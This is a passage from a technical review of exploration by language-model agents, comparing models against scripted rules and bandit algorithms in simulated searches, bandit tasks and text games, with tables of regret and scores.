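Suppose the best option is worth 10, and the agent tests options worth 5 and 7 and picks the 5. Its exploration loss is 3 (10 − 7) and its selection loss is 2 (7 − 5). Testing the same options again would make the agent less likely to pick the 5 over the 7, but would use up tests that could have found the 10.

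*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) splits regret in a related way for agents that collect balls in rooms and mazes. A program calculates the most an agent could earn from what it already knows, and any remaining shortfall must come from missing information. In one example, a scouting trip would look like a failure if judged by reward alone, because it raises the agent's regret from 6 to 12, but it is useful because it cuts the part due to missing information from 6 to 3.

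### A simulated laboratory with 60 measurements

Karim and Keon built Wellocate, a simulated laboratory in which an agent searches for the best of 160,000 candidates. Each candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, with a hidden value of up to 8.76. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds and then names one candidate.

Only 7% of candidates are viable, meaning that the agent can measure them. If the agent orders one that isn't viable, the program rejects the order and prompts the agent for a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses the slot. About 15% of valid orders also fail at random. Viable candidates tend to be close together, so changing one letter of a good candidate is a sensible way to search.

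Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the candidate's value. If the agent measures two candidates worth 8.0 and 7.5 once each, the worse one will look better about 27% of the time. With four measurements of each, the chance falls to 11%.

Of the three *landscapes*, or tables of values, the grid is synthetic, and GB1 and PhoQ come from laboratory data on real proteins. Karim and Keon scrambled the letters of the protein data because models may have memorized the published results. When they left the real letters in GB1, Opus 4.7 named the best measured variant in the first round in 11 of 20 campaigns.

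They compared five models with three scripted rules:

- **Guessing rule:** in each round, it re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times and fills the other slots with untried candidates one letter away. It has to guess which are viable.
- **Informed rule:** it works the same way but knows which candidates are viable.
- **Model-guided rule:** it scores each letter in each position by the average reading of the candidates that contain it, then uses the scores to choose new candidates. It also re-tests one leading candidate per round and its best four in the last three rounds.

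The table gives the share of slots each agent spent on candidates it had already ordered, and the average true value of its final pick:

| Agent | Grid: re-tests | Grid: pick | GB1: re-tests | GB1: pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
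| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| *Guessing rule* | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| *Informed rule* | 23% | 8.00 | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |
| *Model-guided rule* | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |

On the grid, every model's pick was worse than the guessing rule's, though the differences were modest. Every grid campaign starts from a known candidate worth 6.87, so the most an agent can gain is 1.89. The guessing rule gained 1.00, and the models gained between 0.75 and 0.89.

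The rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests for each landscape after seeing which number worked best. A version that never re-tests scored 7.71 on the grid, about the same as the models. The models also used little or no extended reasoning.

The models differed much more on the protein landscapes. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested almost all the time and found almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was 0.28 above the guessing rule's, but it named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns. When Karim and Keon counted those 12 as one result, the margin of error for the difference included zero. When the rule faced the same random errors and failures as Sol, Sol was 0.06 behind. The safest conclusion is that Sol and the rule did about equally well.

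### Why only a list of candidates helped

The split of the losses on the grid shows that the models had different problems:

| Agent | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| *Guessing rule* | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek chose well among the candidates they tested, but they tested too few and kept re-testing the same ones. Karim and Keon tried three ways to help the models, each based on a possible reason for the re-testing.

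A *ledger* with the number of readings, the average and the standard error for each candidate should help if the models were losing track of their results. A *landscape note* on how the letters determine the value, and on how viable candidates cluster, should help if the models didn't know where to look. The *Menu*, a list of ten untried candidates, should help if they were short of new ones. Each candidate on the Menu differs by one letter from one of the agent's best three, and a simple model fitted to the agent's readings ranks the list.

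| Change in re-testing, in percentage points | Ledger | Landscape note | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

Only the Menu had a large effect. Without the Menu, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign on GB1, and DeepSeek tested 2.4. With it, both models' final picks improved by more than three units, which closed most of the gap to the guessing rule. On the grid, the Menu helped both models find better candidates, but they chose less well among them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

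Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test candidates because they run out of new ones worth trying. The Menu gives the agent a specific string to try. The ledger describes candidates the agent has already tested, and even the landscape note gives only general advice, which the agent must turn into a specific string itself.

In a larger set of grid campaigns with these three models, the program rejected 72% of the new candidates the models proposed and 74% of those the guessing rule proposed, so the models were not unusually bad at guessing. But the rule kept guessing and had 83 rejections per campaign, while the models averaged 17. The models seem to have stopped proposing new candidates much sooner than the rule did. The risk of losing slots doesn't explain this, because the models still used at least 75% of their slots for re-tests when rejections didn't use up a slot.

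Even with the Menu, the three models re-tested more than half the time on the grid, so a shortage of ideas probably doesn't fully explain the repeats. In a separate one-round test, the prompt stated that readings were exact and every possible candidate was valid. Re-testing could therefore teach the models nothing, but between 24% and 56% of their choices were still repeats. Noise raised this to between 62% and 95%, so the models did respond to uncertainty, but they repeated too often even without it.

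A fitted model also ranks the Menu's candidates, so some of the improvement may come from that ranking and not from the language model's own choices. By contrast, the language model itself writes DORA's candidate lists in text games, so those lists contain only options it can generate.

Models may suggest more candidates when the options have meaning. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models are useful for suggesting candidates in large sets of meaningful options. On GB1, Opus's average pick rose from 4.78 with scrambled letters, which have no such meaning, to 7.59 with the real protein letters, and its re-testing fell from 63% to 51%. Memorized results probably explain much of this change. Text-game commands are ordinary language, so a shortage of candidates may be less severe in text games.

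Testing more candidates is not enough if they are poorly chosen. When Karim and Keon turned on medium reasoning for Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the grid, the models tested 4 to 7 more candidates per campaign, but their final picks got worse by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the best candidates they found were worse. Raising the temperature to 1 hardly changed re-testing in Opus or DeepSeek but reduced it by 5.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

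### Trusting a single reading

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the grid. It explored about as well as the guessing rule, but in 78% of campaigns its final pick was a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule. When an agent picks the highest of dozens of single readings, it tends to pick a candidate whose reading was high by chance.

To see whether a final check would fix this, Karim and Keon replayed Gemini's campaigns and used the last four slots to re-test its leading candidates. Spreading the re-tests over the top three recovered 23% of the selection loss, and using the last two rounds for re-tests recovered 27%. Too many candidates had only one reading for a few late checks to identify the best one. Karim and Keon suggest that an agent needs to re-test throughout the campaign, though they didn't test this on Gemini.

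Another of their results suggests that too little re-testing is not the whole problem. They trained a small policy, which is not a language model, on other synthetic landscapes. On the same grid campaigns, it used 10% of slots for re-tests, against 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of its re-tests only retried failed orders. Its average pick was still better, at 7.87 against 7.69. An agent can therefore re-test little and still get a good result if it chooses its new candidates well.

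### Three searches with traps

Models sometimes fail to explore even when the feedback contains no noise. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three search tasks in which each try returns an exact result and the score is the best result found. Each task contains a trap, an option that looks good early but leads to no further improvement.

In *HillSearch*, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve over the range 0 to 10. The main test has seven broad hills, each at most 5 high, and one narrow peak that is 20 high. The peak rises above the hills on only about 2.5% of the range, so an agent that stays near the first hill it finds will probably miss it.

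In *TreeSearch*, the agent searches a branching network and can only query nodes next to ones it has already seen. Three of the six main branches are traps, whose values start at 2 and soon level off. The values on a good branch start at 1 and rise by 4 with each step, up to 45. An agent can tell the two apart at the second node, which is worth 5 on a good branch and 3 on a trap. It could check two nodes on every branch with 12 queries and reach the end of a good branch with ten more.

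In *MaxSatSearch*, the agent sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four switches, and the other 40 provide no information about how to set those four. Changing one switch at a time can therefore raise the score slowly without ever meeting the repeated condition, whereas setting all 15 at random meets it one time in 16.

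JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a program of a few lines for each task. The HillSearch program spreads 80% of its queries across the range and uses the rest near the best point found. The TreeSearch program picks the next node at random but favors nodes whose parent had a high value. The MaxSatSearch program uses the first half of its queries to try random settings, then changes one switch at a time. With 24 random settings, it has a 79% chance of meeting the repeated condition before it starts changing single switches.

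The table shows average scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible:

| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with four summaries | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
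| *Short program* | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 scored below the short program on all three tasks. It ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so these scores are not the best it could achieve. But more reasoning didn't help the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose HillSearch score fell from 0.77 to 0.58 at the medium setting. The programs suit these traps, but on HillSearch and MaxSatSearch they beat all the models over a wide range of settings.

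### Splitting the budget and summarizing the history

JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that dividing 48 queries across four separate runs can't beat the best possible single run, because one run could make exactly the same queries. The models' gains from dividing the queries therefore show how badly they use a single long run.

A restart helps when the chance of success grows slowly with the length of a run. Let $q(x)$ be the chance of success with budget $x$. Splitting it into $p$ runs helps if

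$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(x/p)\bigr)^p > q(x) .$$

For example, if a full run succeeds 30% of the time and a run a quarter as long succeeds 15% of the time, four short runs have a 48% chance ($1 - 0.85^4$) of at least one success.

Splitting the query budget across several runs suits TreeSearch because Qwen2.5-7B usually follows whichever branch it enters to the end. If each run picks a branch at random, at least one of four will enter a good branch 94% of the time. However, the end of a good branch is 12 nodes from the start. When the total budget was 36, each of the four runs had only nine queries, too few to reach the end, and could score at most 0.73. Splitting gave Qwen no benefit at that budget.

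For GPT-5, only the TreeSearch gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. Splitting the tries across several runs works best when the agent can identify the best result without error. In a noisy search, taking the highest reading from several runs would favor lucky readings, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

JafariRaviz and colleagues suspected that a long history was misleading the model, so they also tested *periodic summaries*, which replace the full history several times during a run. Summaries improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all three tasks, and again on 50 more versions of each task, but the model still scored well below the short programs. The researchers didn't test summaries on larger models.

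Besides recording results, these summaries suggest what to try next. The HillSearch summary lists the unexplored gaps in the range, and the TreeSearch summary lists nodes to query next and warns against blindly following the last path. They resemble the Menu more than the ledger, which may be why they helped and the ledger didn't. The experiment can't separate the benefit of these suggestions from that of a shorter history.

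### How noise changes which mistake is costly

When answers are exact, there is no selection loss in the three search tasks, because the agent's score is the best result it has seen. All lost points therefore come from exploration. Re-testing an option wastes a try, but Qwen2.5-7B sometimes found a good setting in MaxSatSearch and queried it repeatedly.

The value of re-testing depends on the size of the noise relative to the differences between the best options. On the Wellocate grid, the ten best candidates lie within about a third of a standard deviation of the noise, so a single reading of each can hardly rank them, and the guessing rule did best with one re-test per round. The ten best are spread over about three standard deviations on GB1 and almost seven on PhoQ, and there the rule did best with no re-tests. Re-testing began to help on these two only when Karim and Keon raised the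 noise to about four times its normal level on PhoQ and eight times on GB1.

Re-testing can therefore do almost no harm on one task and severe harm on another. DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested more than 90% of the time on both the grid and GB1, but it finished only 0.11 behind the guessing rule on the grid and more than 5 units behind on GB1.

Most text games are closer to the exact searches, so re-testing a command usually wastes a turn. Grams and colleagues count such repeats as redundant in their mazes. A command that failed earlier may still work once the situation has changed, such as opening a door after finding its key, but trying it then is a new test.

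An agent can fail to use what it finds even when the replies it gets contain no noise. In a text game, for example, it can find the pepper but fail to cook it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, placed agents on partly hidden maps with no noise and measured failures to explore separately from failures to use what the agent had learned. Even frontier models struggled, and different models failed in different ways.

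## Combining language models with bandit algorithms

Bandit algorithms explore reliably but must be given their options. Language models can generate options but often explore badly, so researchers have tried to combine the two. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) breaks a bandit algorithm into parts such as the set of arms, the reward signal and the rule that picks an arm. A language model can take over any of these parts, and the choice of part affects what the combined agent needs from its environment.

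### A bandit rule that picks the action

In *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model does the reasoning and a bandit algorithm chooses the action. The system is a ReAct agent that handles requests by calling software tools from a list. The model's weights stay fixed. At each step, the model writes a thought, and a program then reads the model's *hidden state*, a vector $u$ from the last layer just before the model would name a tool.

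An ordinary model multiplies $u$ by a fixed set of weights for each possible next word and favors the highest result. OLIVIA replaces these with weights for each tool that it learns from feedback. It uses LinUCB, a version of UCB for *contextual bandits*, in which an arm's value depends on the current situation. For each tool $a$, the program stores a matrix $A_a$ and a vector $b_a$, and it picks the valid tool with the highest

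$$\hat\theta_a^\top u + \alpha\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1} u}, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a .$$

The first term estimates the tool's reward in this situation. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large if the agent has rarely used the tool in similar situations, and $\alpha$ sets its size. After the agent uses tool $a$ and receives reward $r$, the program updates only that tool's record:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + u u^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r u .$$

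Suppose exactly the same situation keeps coming up, and $u$ has length 1. If the agent has used a tool there $n$ times and earned a reward $k$ times, the tool's score is

$$\frac{p + k}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}},$$

where $p$ is its score before any feedback. This is nearly the simple UCB index from the five-button bandit, with the starting score counted as one extra observation. If the agent then meets a situation whose vector is at right angles to $u$, this experience has no effect, and the bonus is back at its full size.

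Yu and colleagues take each tool's starting score from the model's embedding of the tool's name, intending to pass on the model's prior knowledge. One of their examples suggests that this passes on little. In the third task of a run, the agent had to get a short web link, and it chose six tools, all for films, television, video or music. When the same task came up again as task 935, the agent's first three choices were still wrong, but its next three were the three correct tools. It picked one of these just after the model had written that all tasks were complete, so that choice had little to do with what the model had written.

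The agent needs feedback after every choice. In these tests, it receives a reward of 1 if the chosen tool is in the task's answer key and it has not already used up that entry, and 0 otherwise. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools the agent chose. CLIN is an agent that keeps written notes and updates them after each task.

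| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: ReAct | CLIN | OLIVIA | Mistral-7B: ReAct | CLIN | OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA beat ReAct in all eight comparisons and CLIN in seven, mostly by modest amounts. The results are averages over three random task orders, reported without error margins. Part of the lead probably comes from better information, since plain ReAct learns nothing from the answer key and CLIN revises its notes only between tasks. Tasks outside a benchmark usually have no answer key, so OLIVIA would need another source of feedback.

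The method depends heavily on this step-by-step signal. In a simulation with known rewards, the agent chose the best action 98% of the time when it received a reward after each step, and 36% of the time when it received one only at the end. Its regret after 100 rounds was 8.2 in the first case and 56.3 in the second.

### A model that proposes options

A language model can instead supply the arms. Harris and Slivkins call the model only once, to suggest a few candidates from a huge set, and then run UCB1 on those candidates for 1,000 rounds.

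In one test, the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards depended on one user's ratings. With 10 films to choose from, UCB1 collected 735 points out of a possible 1,000 when Mistral-7B had suggested the films, 672 when Qwen-2.5 had, and 570 when the films were random. With 19 films, UCB1 collected about 675 points with either model's suggestions, compared with 617 with one random film from each genre.

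In another test, GPT-4o reads the abstract of a scientific paper and suggests titles, and the reward is how close a suggestion is in meaning to the real title. Across six fields of physics, UCB1 earned average rewards of 0.68 to 0.83 when choosing among five suggestions, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for titles that a standard search method picked from other papers. But a single suggestion from GPT-4o, which leaves UCB1 nothing to explore, already earned 0.63 to 0.81. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the model's first guess, and only a little came from having several to try.

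Harris and Slivkins also tested the opposite arrangement, in which the model only has to pick the best action from past results. On five-button bandits, GPT-5 mini always found the button with the highest average, even from a raw list of results. GPT-4 often failed at this, which may explain part of its poor play in the 2024 bandit experiments.

Contextual problems, in which each button's reward depends on two or more numbers on a screen, were harder. GPT-4o was compared with a linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between those numbers and each button's reward. With five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 past rounds, GPT-4o picked the best button at most about 60% of the time, even when a program shortened the history to the most relevant cases. The regression did much better, as expected when the true relation is linear.

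In a text-based version, which is more like a game, the situation is an item in a room, the actions include eating the item and leaving the room, and the rewards are nonlinear. The regression was right only 70% of the time, but every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse. Letting GPT-4o run Python code had helped with the numerical problem but produced the worst result here. So it seems better to have these models suggest options than to have them work out the best one from many numerical rewards.

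### A model that estimates values

The model can also predict how good each option is and leave the choice to a formula. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, call their version LLMP-UCB. For each arm, a program asks the model several times to predict the reward, at a temperature of 0.6. It takes the mean $\hat\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_a$ of the answers and picks the arm with the highest

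$$\hat\mu_a + \beta\hat\sigma_a ,$$

with $\beta = 1$. A *joint* version asks for predictions for all the arms in one prompt and repeats that prompt several times.

The researchers compared both versions with LinUCB and with a model that picks the arm directly. The task was to recommend films, and they varied what determined the reward. The table gives average regret over five runs:

| What determines the reward | LinUCB | Model picks the arm | LLMP-UCB | LLMP-UCB, joint |
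|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| A language model's judgment | 43.2 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Linear formula | 36.6 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| Piecewise linear formula | 181.6 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Polynomial | 351.9 | 302.7 | 378.6 | 374.2 |
| Sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 |

Language models most clearly outperform in the first row, where the reward depends on text. In the second row, the joint version matches the model that picks for itself. A language model also set the rewards there, which may favor agents built on one. Berdica and colleagues write that one of their two versions always matches or beats the model that picks for itself, but the polynomial row is an exception.

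The spread of the model's answers is also a doubtful measure of uncertainty because, unlike UCB's bonus, it doesn't depend on how many times the agent has tested the arm. If the model gives the same wrong prediction every time, $\hat\sigma_a$ is zero and the arm gets no bonus, however little the agent has tested it.

A language model may not be needed at all. On a banking dataset, an agent has to sort customer messages into 77 types and learns only whether each answer was right. LinUCB, working on numerical embeddings of the messages, often matched or beat the language-model agents at a fraction of the cost. Berdica and colleagues turn this into a two-step test:

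1. Ask whether judging an option takes an understanding of the text that goes beyond similarity in meaning. If so, use a language model. If the reward depends only on numbers or structure, use a numerical bandit.
2. If the answer is unclear, run LinUCB on embeddings of several sizes. If small or medium ones nearly match the language model's accuracy, the language model is not worth its cost.

Judged by the first step, a text game probably does need a language model, because commands with similar meanings can have quite different results.

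### A model that carries out Thompson sampling

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) have language models carry out the steps of an existing algorithm, *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, which extends Thompson sampling to multi-step tasks. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one guess about how the whole environment works, with probability proportional to the guess's plausibility. It acts as if the guess were true until the episode ends, then updates its beliefs.

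Classic versions store these beliefs as probability tables, which is impractical for most tasks described in words. Here, the beliefs are a written summary of what the agent knows and how unsure it is about the rest. Three separately prompted models use it:

- The *sampler* reads the summary and writes one specific, plausible guess.
- The *policy* reads the guess and the current situation, and writes the best action if the guess is true.
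- The *updater* reads the record of the episode and rewrites the summary.

One of their tests is a lock with a code of three different digits. The agent gets eight attempts and learns after each digit whether it is correct, in the code but elsewhere, or absent. Suppose it enters 4-7-1 and learns that 4 is absent, 7 is correct and 1 belongs elsewhere. The code must then start 1-7, and seven digits remain possible for the last place. The sampler might guess 1-7-9, which the policy then enters. If that fails, the updater rules out 9. None of the three prompts contains an instruction to explore, but the agent tries new codes because each guess has to fit what it has already learned.

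On this lock and on the word game Wordle, the posterior-sampling agent had lower regret than three other language-model agents. In Wordle, the best of the three, running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, still did not clearly beat the posterior-sampling agent running on the weaker GPT-4o.

On the hard five-arm bandit, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only with the sampler at a temperature of 1.2, one of four that the researchers tried on this bandit with 20 runs each. At a temperature of 1 or below, the sampler's guesses tended to favor the arm with the most successes so far, so in many runs the agent played almost greedily. A program can draw from the exact distributions with very little computation, so this test mainly checks that the models can follow the algorithm. The method is more useful for problems where nobody can write down the distributions.

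The method also depends on the strength of the model. In *RiverSwim*, a swimmer can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream, where each stroke succeeds 35% of the time, for a reward of 1. With GPT-4o, regret on a river of three positions grew linearly because the model couldn't keep the long summary accurate. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, regret was about as low as for the classic algorithm. On a longer river, the policy model again failed to plan well, even with o1-mini.

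The agent's success also depends on the language model's initial list of possibilities. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a complaint, and the agent had 20 turns to find the real one. It often succeeded but could not recover if the list omitted the real cause. When the researchers made sure the list included the real cause, without marking it as the answer, the agent did far better than the alternatives.

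### Training a model to explore

Nie and colleagues try to teach the model itself to act like UCB, whereas the approaches above add a program or extra prompts around the model. They record UCB playing many bandits and fine-tune the model to predict UCB's next choice from the history. For comparison, they put five of these recordings in the prompt as examples, or give the model each arm's estimated reward and exploration bonus, so that it only has to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest total.

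They score each set-up by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other set-ups in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs. Ties don't count as wins. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the best history format for each of the two methods that use recordings, the results were:

| Set-up | Win rate, ordinary bandits | Win rate, contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 0.0% |
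| Estimates and bonuses in the prompt | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Five UCB recordings in the prompt | 50.2% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB recordings | 65.6% | 89.3% |
| *UCB or LinUCB* | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Before fine-tuning, Flash hardly improved with experience. Given a summary of its history, it chose the best arm in 9.3% of the first 100 rounds and 10.7% of all 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

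To measure how training affected regret, Nie and colleagues fitted each regret curve with a sum of two main terms, one growing like a power of $\log T$ and the other linearly in $T$. A good explorer's regret should have no linear term. Fine-tuning made Flash's regret grow sublinearly, but the much smaller Gemma models still had linear regret under nearly all methods.

Training on easy five-arm bandits raised Flash's win rate on hard 20-arm bandits from 34.0% to 48.4%. On contextual bandits, however, the 89.3% win rate depends on a program that still calculates LinUCB's estimates and bonuses during play. With only the raw history in training and play, the fine-tuned model's win rate was 28.6%.

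Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, with no expert to copy. They aimed to correct the greediness and frequency bias they had measured. The model writes a short chain of reasoning and an action, and training makes it more likely to repeat reasoning that led to higher rewards. An answer with no valid action carries a five-point penalty.

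Training lowered regret in both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. On ten-arm bandits, the smaller model tried about 40% of the arms at least once before training and about 52% after 30,000 updates. That share had fallen at 10,000 updates, so a short training run could have made the model greedier. Frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained at most ten repeats of one action, the model chose that action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. The bias stayed strong after long runs of repeats.

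They also tried adding standard exploration methods during training and play. Epsilon-greedy at 0.1 replaces about five of the model's 50 choices with random ones. Other values of epsilon did no better. If the model alone would leave five of ten arms untried, five random choices would reach about two of them on average, some late in the run. Having a program try every arm once at the start worked best. Giving the model one extra point during training each time it tried a new arm raised coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further.

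Copying an expert worked better than reinforcement learning where an expert existed. When the researchers trained the small model on 1.6 million of UCB's decisions, its regret was about as low as UCB's. But reinforcement learning also works on tasks that UCB can't play, such as tic-tac-toe. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, it raised the small model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves. Without the list, the trained model reached only 0.45.

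### What a text game can supply

The methods make quite different demands:

| Method | List of valid actions | Reward after each step | Access to the model | Extra model calls during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVIA | needed | needed | reads hidden states | none |
| Model suggests options, UCB1 picks | the model writes it | needed | none | one, at the start |
| LLMP-UCB | needed | needed | none | several per option on every turn |
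| Posterior sampling | not needed | not needed, but each episode must be informative | none | two per episode |
| Fine-tuning on UCB's choices | needed | needed | changes weights | none |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | very helpful | needed in the bandit tests | changes weights | none |

Extra calls are the easiest requirement to meet, because a text game doesn't advance until the player acts, and TALES limits turns, not calls. But they can still be expensive. If LLMP-UCB made five predictions for each of 20 commands, a 100-turn game would take 10,000 calls, while the joint version would take 500. Access to hidden states or weights depends only on using an open model, not on the game.

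A list of valid actions is harder to get, because TALES doesn't provide one and the valid actions change from turn to turn. An agent could use its own candidate list instead, as Auto-Explore does. This would not be enough for OLIVIA, which keeps a separate record for each action and improved over hundreds of tasks that reused the same tools. Most commands come up only a few times in a 100-turn game, and LinUCB can't use its record for "open fridge" to evaluate "open cupboard".

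A useful reward at each step is the hardest thing for a bandit algorithm to get from a text game. Points are rare, and AlfWorld gives only one, at the end. Even frequent points would mislead a bandit rule that learns from immediate rewards. In the kitchen, LinUCB would learn to cook but not to open the fridge, because opening it earns no immediate points. A designer could instead reward each new observation, much as Ye and colleagues rewarded coverage when they trained agents in text games. But the agent would then learn to seek novelty whether or not it helped with the task.

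In a deterministic game, UCB1 would also waste turns retesting the same candidates. Harris and Slivkins's proposal step therefore suits a text game much better than the algorithm that follows it.

Posterior sampling seems the best fit, because much of the uncertainty in a text game is about hidden facts that a model can describe in words. In the kitchen, the summary might record that the pepper is not on the counter and could be in the fridge, the pantry or the garden. The sampler guesses the garden, and the policy sends the agent there. The main obstacle is that the algorithm updates its beliefs only between episodes, and a whole 100-turn game is one episode, so the agent would keep looking for the pepper in the garden until the game ended. It would have to update its summary and draw a new guess every few turns, which Arumugam and Griffiths did not test. The updater would also have little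 to record after a reply such as "Nothing happens", whereas the lock gives precise feedback on every digit.

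## Whether more exploration raises scores in text games

In their main experiment, Gurjar and colleagues tested whether agents that explore more score higher. They ran four open models released in 2024 on all 122 TALES tasks, using Auto-Explore and five prompt-only baselines: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought, ReAct and Prompt Explore. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

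### Auto-Explore against five prompts

The first number in each cell is Auto-Explore's average score, and the second is the best score among the five baselines:

| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 45.40 / 31.43 | 51.17 / 48.93 | 2.78 / 2.78 | 19.01 / 13.49 | 1.42 / 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.15 / 43.07 | 52.89 / 60.38 | 2.78 / 0 | 16.85 / 15.94 | 2.17 / 2.88 |
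| Mistral Small 22B | 74.28 / 62.25 | 43.12 / 42.46 | 2.78 / 0 | 32.43 / 26.70 | 2.92 / 3.37 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.12 / 67.03 | 85.33 / 83.87 | 16.67 / 16.67 | 63.40 / 54.35 | 5.22 / 5.57 |

Auto-Explore has the highest score in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, ties in two and trails in five, including all four on Jericho. The fifth is Llama-3.1 8B on TextWorldExpress, where ReAct scored 7.5 points higher.

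Only four of the 13 leads are more than twice the combined standard error of the two averages: Qwen's in TextWorld and ScienceWorld, Mistral's in TextWorld, and Llama-3.1 70B's in ScienceWorld. Llama-3.1 8B's 7-point lead in TextWorld is about one standard error. Two of the ablations give 44.74 and 41.89 for the same agent in the same games, close to Prompt Explore's 43.07.

However, comparing Auto-Explore with the best of five baselines favors the baselines, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. Against zero-shot prompting alone, Auto-Explore scored higher in 19 of the 20 cells. The zero-shot scores also look sound, since Cui and colleagues ran the same four models with a similar prompt, and 18 of their 20 averages are within five points of Gurjar and colleagues' averages. In the other two cases, both in TextWorld, Gurjar and colleagues' baseline is higher.

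The wording of a prompt can affect scores more than the exploration method does. In TextWorldExpress, Llama-3.1 8B scored 24.72 with chain-of-thought and 60.38 with ReAct, although both prompts include an instruction to reason before acting. That gap is more than twice Auto-Explore's largest gain over zero-shot prompting.

The AlfWorld results include very few successes. Each model attempted 12 tasks in each of three runs with each method, so one success in 36 attempts gives a score of 2.78%. If one run scores 8.33% and the other two score 0, the standard error is also 2.78, which matches the reported "2.78 ± 2.78". Auto-Explore's leads with Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral therefore each come from one successful attempt. Llama-3.1 70B succeeded in six of 36 attempts with Auto-Explore, six with ReAct and four with zero-shot prompting.

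### New observations without new points

Agents see more of each game with Auto-Explore. Using Llama-3.1 8B, Gurjar and colleagues found that Auto-Explore produced more than twice as many different observations per episode as the prompting baselines in TextWorld and ScienceWorld, and substantially more in AlfWorld. It also used fewer tokens than ReAct in TextWorld, so extra computation can't explain its lead over ReAct there.

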